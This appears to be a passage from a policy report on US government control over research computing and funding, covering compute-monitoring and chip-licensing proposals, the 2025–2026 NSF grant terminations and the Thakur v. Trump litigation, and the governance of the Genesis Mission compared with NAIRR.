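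Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. If officials search 10,000 computing jobs, 100 of which break a rule, with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it will flag 95 of the jobs that break the rule and 495 that don't. More than four in five alarms will be false. Power records alone are even less precise, because they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a large molecular simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would mislead a regulator.

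An official could still get a good idea of what the imagined researcher is doing by combining records, without reading any of her code. Her bill shows 256 GPUs for six weeks. Network logs might show her downloading the model that her government uses, and chip activity might suggest that she is mostly running it rather than training a new one. The official could also use her name to find her earlier papers on hidden goals.

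A reporting threshold would keep records of jobs below it from a regulator, but the records would still exist. The operator of a shared computer, such as those NAIRR uses, sees every job, however small. Researchers who use public machines therefore depend on limits on what the operator keeps and shares.

### Reporting only totals

The simplest way to protect users is to give the regulator less information about them. A cloud company could report only its customers' combined compute use, or name only those who pass the threshold. Cloud companies already have the necessary records, so they could start immediately.

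Reporting only totals still leaves the detailed records with the company, and an official could later demand those records. It also makes evasion easier, since a developer who splits a training run among five companies may not appear in any company's report. If the companies pooled their records to catch such cases, they would create the central database that Sastry and colleagues warn about. Totals can also reveal an individual's use. If only one person at a university works on AI safety, reporting the total for that field discloses that person's use.

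### Checks that reveal a single fact

A chip could instead confirm one fact about a job without revealing anything else. Some chips already contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. This area could check a training run and send the regulator a signed statement that it used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator would verify the signature with a public key and would never see the model or its data.

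Nvidia's H100 has a sealed area of this kind. Ansari reported that, as of April 2026, the system did not work across several GPUs at once, while companies train leading models on thousands. The technology is therefore best suited to small jobs, which a regulator has least reason to check. Security is another weakness, because researchers have repeatedly broken into similar areas on Intel processors.

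Inspectors could also check a training run after it ends. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether the results match. To protect secrets, they could do this on a computer that both sides trust. Ansari thinks more research is needed on this method and on chips that count their own operations without letting owners falsify the count. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner could tamper with them.

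New chip features would also take years to come into wide use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began at the end of 2026, governments could not rely on these features until about 2032 at the earliest.

These checks protect privacy only if someone controls which questions officials may ask. A chip could confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, but it could also confirm that a researcher had not trained a model on a banned set of documents. The second answer reveals just as little information, but it would be an effective tool of censorship. Officials could also learn a great deal by asking many questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. A law would therefore have to limit both the subjects and the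 number of questions.

### Licences and shared keys

Some designs would go beyond checking and let a chip run only with permission. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a valid digital licence to perform any operations. In a similar scheme that Ansari reviews, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal speed.

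O'Gara and colleagues want to aim such mechanisms at the few companies developing the most advanced AI, and present them as options that governments may decline to use. They argue that reliable monitoring could make trade freer, because officials who could see what exported chips were doing might have less need to bar whole countries from buying them. They also warn that careless design could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

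Licensing would be a major change for researchers. A department that owns eight GPUs can currently use them for any research without permission. If those chips needed a government licence, officials could stop the research by letting the licence expire. They would no longer need to own the computer or fund the project to control it. Exempting small numbers of chips would help, but the exemption would have to be built into the hardware or the licensing rules before anyone needed it.

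Shared control could make it harder for one government or official to abuse this power. Several parties would each hold a key, and a chip would start a large training run only after enough of them had signed. Nuclear weapons have similar locks. Some proposed treaties on advanced AI depend on such an arrangement, but Ansari rates it speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Designers have not decided who would hold the keys or what would happen if a keyholder failed to respond.

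Sastry and colleagues point out that shared keys can concentrate power as well as divide it. If every key holder must agree, each one can veto the research. Key holders also need information about a training run to judge it, so the system could spread sensitive details to more people. Requiring only a majority removes the individual veto but gives less protection to a country or company that the majority dislikes.

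Shared keys could protect usage data much sooner, because they need no new chips. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret among several people so that a set number of them can recover it together, but any smaller group learns nothing. A public computing centre could encrypt its old logs and give one share of the key to its own security staff, one to a university and one to a judge. Any two shares would open the logs. Staff could still investigate a break-in, but a minister who wanted to know who had been testing the government's chatbot would have to persuade two of the three holders.

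## Research subjects cut off from US federal support, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants on subjects that the Trump administration opposed, including diversity and misinformation. A federal appeals court later found that the NSF and two other agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending some grants because of the views they seemed to express. There is no well-documented case of officials also taking away researchers' computing time.

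### The April 2025 terminations

On 18 April 2025 the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a new statement of priorities. Projects to bring more people into science had to be open to all Americans, and research that mattered only to groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex no longer fitted the agency's priorities. The NSF started cancelling active awards the same day, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) lists diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects.

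Press reports described cancelled projects on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) and on tools for getting around internet censorship in other countries. The NSF would still fund studies of people's protected characteristics if those characteristics were essential to the research question and the work matched its priorities. Research on AI bias, such as a test of whether a face-recognition system fails more often on people with dark skin, might qualify, but an applicant could not be sure.

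The NSF at first declined to say how many awards it had ended or what they were worth, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, announced 402 cancelled grants and savings of $233 million. After further rounds, outside counts had passed 1,500 awards by the end of May, originally worth more than $1 billion. Totals differ because some people count the full value of a grant and others only the unspent part. Courts have also restored some of the awards.

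The figures for the University of California vary even more. In July 2026, CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California research grants* (2026) put the cancelled grants at $2 billion. Four months later, CalMatters' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC researchers* (2026) put the grants that courts had ordered restored at roughly $1 billion. The government told the Supreme Court that the grants in dispute before it had only "tens of millions of dollars" left to pay out. The government's figure covers unspent money from two agencies, while the larger figures probably include more agencies and money already spent.

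Zinshteyn (2026) reported in CalMatters that federal agencies had admitted using keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 to screen and end more than a thousand University of California grants. The NSF had told applicants in 2025 that "there is not a list of words" to avoid. Searching for keywords doesn't show what a project argues, and it can easily flag unrelated projects. For example, ecologists measure the diversity of species, and AI researchers try to increase the diversity of training data.

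The NSF also returned new proposals that did not match its priorities, at any stage before a final decision, even after expert reviewers had submitted their assessments. Researchers whose grants it had cancelled could not appeal. The NSF reasoned that it had not accused them of wrongdoing, so there was nothing to dispute. A researcher accused of misconduct could therefore have more right to a hearing than one whose work no longer matched the agency's priorities.

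### The argument over "misinformation"

The administration argued that research on misinformation had helped officials and technology companies suppress lawful speech. The NSF cited an action Trump took on his first day back in office when it said it would not support work against misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. Trump later complained that the agency had spent millions on "AI-powered social media censorship tools".

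He had some evidence for this. In a 2024 report, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee quoted presentation notes from a University of Michigan team that had received NSF money to build a service to address misinformation. The team wrote that the service would help social media companies by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". If a platform removed people's posts on such advice, they would have had little chance to challenge the university's judgment.

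Researchers replied that they study how false claims spread and cannot remove anything, because the platforms decide what users see. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies without deciding the wider question of whether officials' pressure on the companies was lawful. It found that the people suing had not linked the removal of their posts closely enough to that pressure.

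Even if the administration was right about some of the tools, the NSF's policy also covered research that does not silence anyone, such as measuring whether voters can spot a deepfake. The policy also treated opinions unequally, because a project designed to reduce the spread of false claims could lose its funding while one designed to show that such efforts do harm could keep it.

### Political appointees and peer review

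On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order that changed who decides which projects get grants. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (White House, 2025) requires every agency to appoint a senior official to set up a review of its funding announcements and discretionary grants. These officials, mostly political appointees, must discuss applications with the review panels or programme staff before the agency makes awards, and use "their independent judgment" instead of routinely accepting others' recommendations.

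The order requires grants, where applicable, to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Grants may not support racial preferences, illegal immigration or anything that promotes "anti-American values", a phrase the order does not define. Agencies must also try to rewrite existing grants so that they can end them at any time, and must review awards every year. Where feasible, researchers will need an agency's approval each time they draw money for a project.

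The order keeps expert review but makes clear that the results are only advisory. Reviews were already formally advisory at the NSF, where career staff with scientific training could depart from a panel's advice. The order gives this discretion to political appointees instead. Government Executive (2025) reported that federal grant staff worried about political interference and extra bureaucracy.

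Trump argued that elected representatives should control how agencies spend taxpayers' money. He also pointed out that other scientists cannot reproduce many published results, and that complicated applications favour universities that can afford specialist help. The order directs agencies to write announcements in plain language and to avoid funding the same "repeat players". These changes could help smaller universities, which also get little time on shared national computers. But agencies could simplify applications and spread the money more widely without giving appointees a say over individual projects.

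It is unclear how far the order applies to public compute. It covers cooperative agreements, which the NSF commonly uses to fund large shared facilities, so appointees could review the funding of an organisation that runs a computing programme. The order does not mention allocations of computing time. If the operator allocates time itself, an appointee may never see an individual proposal, but could threaten the operator's next award.

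In May 2026 the White House budget office and 41 other agencies jointly proposed putting such controls into regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal would give political appointees final approval of research grants, Vergano reported in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research grants* (2026). The budget office's guidance currently binds grant recipients only after each agency adopts it through its own rules. Under the proposal, future changes to the guidance would apply automatically.

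The proposed grant rule drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The budget office wanted to finish the rule by 1 October. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress delayed it through a temporary spending law that Trump signed on 2 September. Granted AI, a company that helps grant applicants, reads the law as blocking the rule until 11 December 2026. The August 2025 order remains in force in the meantime.

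### Changes at the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and develop ways of measuring their risks. The institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised cooperation agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from them. NIST instead asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed passages about labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin, work that helps people identify deepfakes.

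Members could still study these subjects with other money. The revision affected what they were expected to contribute to a government project, and the government may choose its own projects' goals. But an institute that tests models for "ideological bias" has to decide which answers are neutral, and a government could use such tests to push companies toward its own views.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included testing whether models pose cybersecurity risks or could help people make biological or chemical weapons. That autumn it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their security weaknesses and tendency to repeat Chinese government positions.

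Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported some technical safety research, including work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), on controlling AI systems and on making them more reliable. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. These priorities suit a researcher looking for hidden goals in a model much better than one studying racial bias in the same model.

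Changes in total federal spending on AI safety research are hard to measure because agencies do not report that spending separately. A project may also continue with the same methods under a different name, which makes comparison over time harder still.

### How losing a grant can cost a researcher compute

A research grant often pays directly for computing. After the 2025 terminations, the NSF reimbursed costs only up to the date each award ended. Suppose the imagined researcher used an NSF grant to rent her 256 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Six weeks would cost about $516,000. If the NSF ended the grant after three weeks, she would have to find the remaining $258,000 elsewhere or stop halfway through the experiment.

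Free public compute would not fully protect a researcher who loses a federal grant, because the grant may also have paid the students and engineers who run the experiments. The compute would also be harder to get, since NAIRR's reviewers look more closely at projects without a merit-reviewed grant.

Researchers who win their funding back in court may still lose time and computing resources. The NSF began cancelling University of California awards in April 2025 and, after a court order, had restored many by 30 June. It kept their original end dates, so researchers who needed the lost weeks back had to apply for an extension. A team that had to lay off its engineer could also lose unused NAIRR computing time, because it expires after a year.

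Someone could probably check how often this has happened by matching the NSF's list of terminated awards with NAIRR's public list of projects and asking the researchers on both whether they finished their experiments. This would miss people who lost a grant and then never applied for computing time.

### Evidence of self-censorship

The best evidence on how researchers respond to political attacks on their grants comes from a dispute in 2003, when members of Congress questioned National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, many of them for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), she reported that about half now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Roughly a tenth said the attack had made them more committed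 to their work.

Every researcher in Kempner's sample had been a target, so her percentages would be too high for scientists in general. Her study also had no comparison group. But the 2003 critics only questioned grants, and the NSF's termination of grants in 2025 could frighten more people.

Many academics were already cautious before the 2025 cuts. In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, surveyed 6,269 faculty members at 55 US universities and colleges, and 35% said they had recently toned down something they wrote to avoid controversy. The question was not limited to research, and the controversy they feared could have come from students or colleagues rather than the government.

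Neither study measured the effect of the 2025 terminations or focused on AI researchers. There are only hints of how researchers responded. The NSF's FAQ includes questions about whether there are words to avoid and whether applicants may withdraw proposals that don't match the new priorities, which they may do until programme staff make a recommendation. A count of withdrawn proposals by subject would show more, but it would miss scientists who changed their wording and kept the same experiment, and those who never wrote a proposal.

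### What the Constitution lets a funder do

The US government does not have to fund research, and when it does, it can choose the subjects. The Supreme Court has limited this freedom in several cases. The outcomes depended largely on whether the government was defining a programme or using its money to suppress an opinion.

| Case | What the funder did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) | Paid for family planning but not for abortion services | Lawful |
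| *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995) | Paid for student publications but refused a Christian newspaper | Unlawful |
| *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) | Had officials consider "decency and respect" when choosing arts grants | Lawful as written |
| *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001) | Paid for legal aid but stopped the lawyers from challenging welfare laws | Unlawful |
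| *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) | Required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution | Unlawful |

No court appears to have applied these cases to computing time, but how some of them would apply is fairly clear. Under *Rust*, officials could probably reserve a supercomputer for medical research and turn away everyone else. Under the 2013 case, they probably could not make a university declare its opposition to AI regulation before letting its scientists log in, because that would control what the university said outside the programme. If officials paid researchers to test AI models but barred them from reporting flaws in the government's own models, the researchers could cite *Velazquez*.

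*Finley* is the hardest to apply. The Court accepted a vague standard because judging art always involves taste, but it warned that officials could not turn subsidies into "a penalty on disfavored viewpoints". An official who rejects a computing proposal as contrary to the national interest may be using a lawful standard to penalize a viewpoint, but the applicant would need evidence that this was the real reason.

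### Thakur v. Trump

In June 2025, six University of California researchers tested these limits by suing on behalf of researchers across the university system. One of them, Neeta Thakur, a doctor in San Francisco, had lost an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant to study how to protect poor and minority communities from wildfire smoke. Another, Jedda Foreman, had lost NSF grants for work on racial equity in science education.

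On 23 June 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF, the EPA and the National Endowment for the Humanities to restore the grants. The NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions within a week. The order protected only University of California researchers, but some of them worked on grants held elsewhere, which probably explains why so many institutions were involved.

On appeal, the government argued that officials should be free to choose among opinions when they award competitive grants. In its later request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Department of Justice noted that the NSF funds about 10,000 of the 50,000 proposals it receives each year, under very broad criteria, and argued that someone has to decide which projects best serve the public. It added that new presidents always bring new priorities. President Biden had directed agencies to favour racial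 equity, and the Department argued that his successor should be able to stop paying for it.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected this argument in May 2026. Its ruling in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) distinguishes between closing a programme and punishing particular opinions within one that stays open. The NSF had kept its programmes but removed individual grants from them. The government had not disputed that it chose those grants because they seemed to favour DEI or environmental justice, which the judges considered viewpoints, not neutral topics.

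The government tried to avoid this distinction by treating each grant as a separate programme that it could stop funding. On that reading, *Rust* would let officials cancel any project for its opinions, and the warning in *Finley* would mean very little. The government replied that the warning applies only when officials use grants to control speech outside the funded work. The judges disagreed because the Court in *Finley* had warned against suppressing ideas "even in the provision of subsidies".

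The government's case is stronger for new grants than for existing ones. With five applicants for every award, a reviewer can usually find a scientific reason to prefer another project. Cancelling a grant that experts have approved is much harder to explain, and in this case the agencies had left a record of their reasons. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on terminations. It quoted a passage in *Finley* that leaves open the possibility of challenging refused grants, but a rejected applicant would rarely have comparable evidence of the agency's reasons.

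### Which court can hear the claim

The researchers lost the other half of the appeal. Many had received form letters whose only explanation was that their work no longer matched the agency's priorities. They argued that ending a grant without a specific explanation was arbitrary and therefore violated the Administrative Procedure Act. The Ninth Circuit held that Judge Lin probably had no power to decide this claim, because it was essentially a contract dispute.

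The Tucker Act sends most contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant. The Supreme Court applied this rule in August 2025, when it let the NIH stop paying nearly $800 million in grants while a lawsuit continued, as WBHM's *Supreme Court allows NIH to stop making nearly $800M in research grants for now* reported. A lower court had found "no reasoned decision-making" behind those cuts.

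A grant is usually an agreement between the government and a university, so the Court of Federal Claims may turn away an individual researcher who did not sign it. Judge Morgan Christen acknowledged this in a separate opinion in *Thakur*, and wrote that the law does not guarantee that every such claim can be heard in a federal court. A university could sue instead, but it may not want to fight an agency that funds hundreds of its other projects.

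The two halves of the ruling give officials a reason to say as little as possible. If officials write that they dislike a project's opinions, the researcher can go to an ordinary federal court and may get her grant back, but she may have no court to go to if they send a form letter and leave no other record. A researcher who lost computing time might avoid the Tucker Act because she would be asking for access to a machine rather than money, though judges have not yet settled that question.

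The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026. No justice publicly dissented, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it. Federal trial courts in nine western states must follow the decision, while those elsewhere may rule differently. The Department of Justice has listed related appeals in five other circuits.

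Lawsuits over other grants have continued. Times Higher Education's *Trump can’t cite changed priorities to terminate grants* (2026) reports that a July 2026 ruling limited the administration's power to end grants by citing changed priorities, though the proposed grant rule could restore that power. Law360's *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told* reports that researchers have asked a California court to let them sue the NIH as a group for suppressing "disfavored" views on subjects such as gender identity and climate change.

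*Thakur* is ongoing, because the courts have so far ruled only on temporary protection. In August 2026 the government asked Judge Lin for a final judgment in its favour. It repeated its argument that the First Amendment does not apply to competitive grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. In its cross-motion for summary judgment (2026), it also argued that the researchers could not sue, because they were not parties to the grants.

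The researchers have settled their claims against the EPA, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). Judge Lin has not yet decided their challenge to the Energy Department's grant terminations. That department also owns the national laboratories' largest supercomputers, so researchers who lose its support could lose funding and a possible source of computing time.

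## The Genesis Mission and the pooling of federal supercomputers, 2025 to 2026

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, commercial cloud systems and federal scientific data in one platform for AI-assisted research. President Trump launched it in November 2025. It has far more computing power than NAIRR, and its founding order gives officials wide control over research topics and who can use the platform. There is no documented case of officials using the platform to punish or reward researchers for their views.

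### What the order set up

Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. It makes the Energy Secretary responsible for an American Science and Security Platform, which is to combine supercomputers, cloud systems, government and company data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. The White House science adviser leads the effort across agencies.

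The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges for the platform, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Sokhansanj and Arnold's (2025) legal analysis, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, pointed out that the order could not create new money or legal powers. The order also left open who could use the platform, and whether it would serve science broadly or mainly national security.

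### Four clauses that affect researchers

The Energy Secretary may choose "a senior political appointee" to oversee the mission's day-to-day work. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs it for the department, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). As an under secretary, Gil is a political appointee chosen by the president. He could delay some projects or favour others, but his position is not evidence that he has overruled expert reviewers. Letting an appointee oversee the mission also adds little to the administration's existing powers, because Trump's August 2025 order on grants had already told agencies to have appointees review awards.

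A second clause requires the Energy Secretary to update the list of challenges every year to reflect scientific progress, national needs and "alignment with my Administration's research and development priorities". Officials can therefore drop a subject because the president has lost interest in it, even if scientists still consider it important. The list grew from 26 challenges to 33 in July 2026, and the additions matched the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2028, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

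One addition to the current list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, is the causes of chronic disease. The document justifies this partly by citing the administration's Make America Healthy Again Commission. This is still ordinary priority-setting, because a study that found a chemical does not cause disease would fit the subject as well as one that found it does.

The order also requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and outside collaborators. The Department of Energy has good reason to be careful, since the same laboratories design nuclear weapons. But the order does not define the standards or limit what officials may ask. The 1985 access clause for university supercomputers at least specified whom it excluded. A group of experts was still drawing up the vetting plan in March 2026, according to the department's slides, *The Genesis Mission Has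 Launched!* (2026). Neither the order nor the slides call for checks on researchers' political views, though the order does not forbid them.

Like most executive orders, the order includes a clause stating that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. A researcher therefore could not sue merely because the department ignored the order's procedures. She could still sue under the First Amendment, as the University of California researchers did in *Thakur*, but the order does not entitle her to an explanation or a hearing.

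### The platform after a year

Researchers reach the platform through the American Science Cloud, which connects data, AI models and computers at the department's laboratories. It uses existing machines such as the exascale computers Frontier and Aurora. The March slides also list Lux, a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, as well as Equinox and Solstice, a partnership with Oracle and Nvidia. Two more supercomputers, Discovery and Doudna, are to follow.

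Under the design, the laboratories share services that confirm users' identities, control access and allocate computing time. A common system makes it easier to trace an intruder who moves from one laboratory to another. It could also let an official look up everything a researcher has run, or shut her out of every laboratory at once. It is unclear who may see the records, or whether a researcher denied access at one laboratory would also be denied at the others.

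The first funding round gave 342 organisations access, according to GovCIO. They include universities and companies as well as federal laboratories. However, the Department of Energy's website for the American Science Cloud describes it mainly as a tool for the department's own scientists that will benefit other researchers as it expands.

Most outside researchers have joined the mission through a $293 million call for proposals issued in March 2026. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department says the call drew more applications than any other in its history. In July it chose 278 projects, 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organisations, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

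By October the total had reached 297. Twelve larger awards announced that month were worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Harvard, UC San Diego and UC Irvine each lead one of the twelve. The administration had frozen Harvard's federal grants in 2025 and was still fighting University of California researchers in court. These three awards are some evidence that officials were not using the mission to punish universities, but they are too few to rule it out.

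### Getting an award and then a computer

The Department of Energy told applicants that a university may lead only one application in each focus area, so researchers with similar interests must compete with their colleagues before the government sees a proposal. A university that fears losing federal money could use this internal selection to hold back a controversial project, and the decision would not appear in any federal record.

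Winning an award does not guarantee computing time. According to an AI-written summary of a department webinar, posted by MIT (2026), successful teams may get time through a separate process after selection, and the department expected demand to exceed supply. The department advised applicants to bring their own computing partnerships where they could, which favours people who already have access.

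In April the Department of Energy added "Availability of computational resources" to the factors that officials may consider when they choose projects, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). This is sensible, because funding an experiment that no computer has time to run would be wasteful. But it also gives officials a reason for refusal that applicants cannot easily check, since they do not know how much computing time other projects will need.

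The small awards leave so little time that an official could make a project fail by delaying its access to computers, without rejecting it. Officials decide after six months, or nine with an extension, whether a team may compete for a larger award. Suppose the imagined researcher won a small award and asked for 256 GPUs for six weeks. If she waited four months for the computers, she would have about two weeks to analyse her results before the six-month decision.

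The order directs the department to write standard agreements on data use, model sharing and trade secrets, and to make outside users follow classification, privacy and export-control rules. It neither requires researchers to submit papers for approval nor guarantees that they may publish, so publication terms may differ from project to project. A team using a company's confidential data, for example, could face limits that would not apply to a team using public data.

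Some results may be usable outside the platform. In August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for advice on a programme to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). A researcher with enough GPUs of her own could test such a model for hidden goals without applying for platform access.

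### Company partners

The mission depends heavily on companies. Google, Anthropic and Nvidia were among the first collaborators, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025). In July 2026, the department put its partners' commitments at more than $800 million. By November, industry had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other support, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). The mission's consortium of outside organisations had grown from about 40 members to about 70.

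Companies contribute partly because they hope for future revenue, according to Host's *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (2026). They may also gain some influence over what the platform studies. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), written for business readers, predicts that companies will be able to suggest subjects for future challenge lists and advises them to seek meetings with the department. Patients, charities and critics of the AI industry could also make suggestions, but few of them have computers to contribute.

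### Subjects outside the list

The 33 challenges cover health, industry, energy and infrastructure, basic science, and national security. Nuclear subjects are prominent, including power stations and waste, and six of the nine security challenges deal with nuclear weapons, materials or threats. No challenge has climate change, wind power or solar power in its title, and none is about how AI affects jobs, elections or civil rights. A project on one of these subjects might still fit under a broader challenge, such as the one on the electricity grid.

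AI safety has no challenge of its own. The closest is "Software Understanding for National Security", whose goal is to find ways to verify that software is safe and secure under all conditions. It focuses on older programs and software from outside suppliers. Its example of the danger is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software killed patients. The imagined researcher could argue that a large AI model is also software that nobody fully understands. But the challenge is mainly about using AI to examine other programs, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that her project did not fit.

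The mission does include some internal safety work. The consortium that builds its AI models has teams called "Safety and Security" and "Model Evaluation", as well as one called "AI Self Improvement". The 2025 law that paid for early work also called for "self-improving" models, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. The first call for proposals had a topic on cybersecurity for scientific work that uses AI, but none on whether people can keep control of self-improving systems. The mission thus appears to treat safety mainly as a service to the platform rather than a question outside researchers can compete to study.

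The order does not ban work on subjects left off the list. It requires the department to connect the resources it uses for the mission, not every computer it owns, and participating agencies may still support other work. However, the order reserves no computing time for those subjects.

### Where the money comes from

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) does not separate new money from existing programmes. The agencies are also contributing data and research facilities, so the total may be a poor measure of how much extra research the mission will pay for.

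Some reports claim that the Energy Department took money from other research to fund the Genesis Mission. Almeida (2026), writing for Granted AI, reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had rejected a proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady. Almeida attributed the cuts to the mission, which he said needed $320 million.

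Another article from the same company, *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* (Griffin, 2026), gives a much larger figure. It reported that the department was moving nearly 10% of the office's $8.4 billion budget to Genesis grants, which would be about $840 million. That is almost three times the value of the call for proposals described in the article. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Neither the size of any transfer nor Gil's denial can be confirmed without a published account of each programme's budget before and after the mission began.

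The administration's 2027 budget request is firmer evidence of what it wanted. It proposed ending the department's research on atmospheric and environmental systems, apart from modelling "aligned with administration priorities", according to the American Institute of Physics. Modelling would lose 76% of its funding, and what remained would focus on using AI and taking part in the Genesis Mission. Computing research would lose only 1%. The plan would have given environmental scientists a strong reason to rewrite their projects as AI projects.

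Congress has been less willing to fund the mission than the White House wanted. The 2025 budget law provided $150 million for related AI work. For 2027, both chambers rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, Wilkinson reported. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for the mission across three offices. A temporary law keeps the department at 2026 spending levels until 11 December 2026. Gil said that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact and that the mission could not reach its full scale without Congress.

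AIP reported that Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about the Genesis Mission at a hearing but warned that it would suffer because the administration had ended billions of dollars in Energy Department grants and fired scientists.

### The case for pooling

Some research is hard to do unless agencies combine their data and computers. About 15,000 American children are diagnosed with cancer each year, but their cancers include hundreds of different diseases, so one hospital may see only a few cases of each. The health department has data from many hospitals, and the Energy Department has computers large enough to train a model on all of them.

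An older partnership suggests that this can succeed. Since 2016 the Department of Veterans Affairs has kept copies of patients' records and genetic data in a secure area at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where approved researchers can analyse them on Frontier. The Department of Energy credits the partnership with more than 50 scientific papers, and with discoveries about suicide risk and prostate cancer that doctors have used. Keeping the data in one place avoids sending copies to dozens of universities, but a single break-in could expose far more people.

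Pooling could save time as well. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, wants one platform where teams can build on each other's results, so that laboratories do not all develop their own AI tools. The department also plans a computing reserve for emergencies. During a pandemic, officials could move many machines to vaccine research within days instead of negotiating with each owner. The White House hopes the mission will double the output of American research, but it is too early to tell whether the platform has sped up research.

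These benefits depend on shared data standards, common software and good security, so the department could preserve them without letting appointees change the research topics each year or leaving rejected users without an explanation. It could keep the technical platform and have an independent panel decide who uses it, although officials would still need the power to act quickly in an emergency.

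### How its governance compares with NAIRR's

| | NAIRR | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSF and other agencies set the priorities; reviewers and a committee of computing providers allocate time | The Energy Secretary and White House science adviser set the challenges; the department chooses projects and allocates time separately |
| On what criteria | Focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need and experience | Innovation, benefit from AI, fit with the department's mission, the team, and available computing |
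| Who is vetted | Everyone must work through an eligible US organisation; some machines have citizenship rules | All users and outside collaborators, under a plan still in preparation in March 2026 |
| What is published | Approved projects, with lead researcher, abstract and computing resources | The list of challenges and announcements of awards; the order requires a yearly report to the president but not to the public |
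| Who can appeal | The operations centre's terms set up no appeals body | The order creates no right of appeal |

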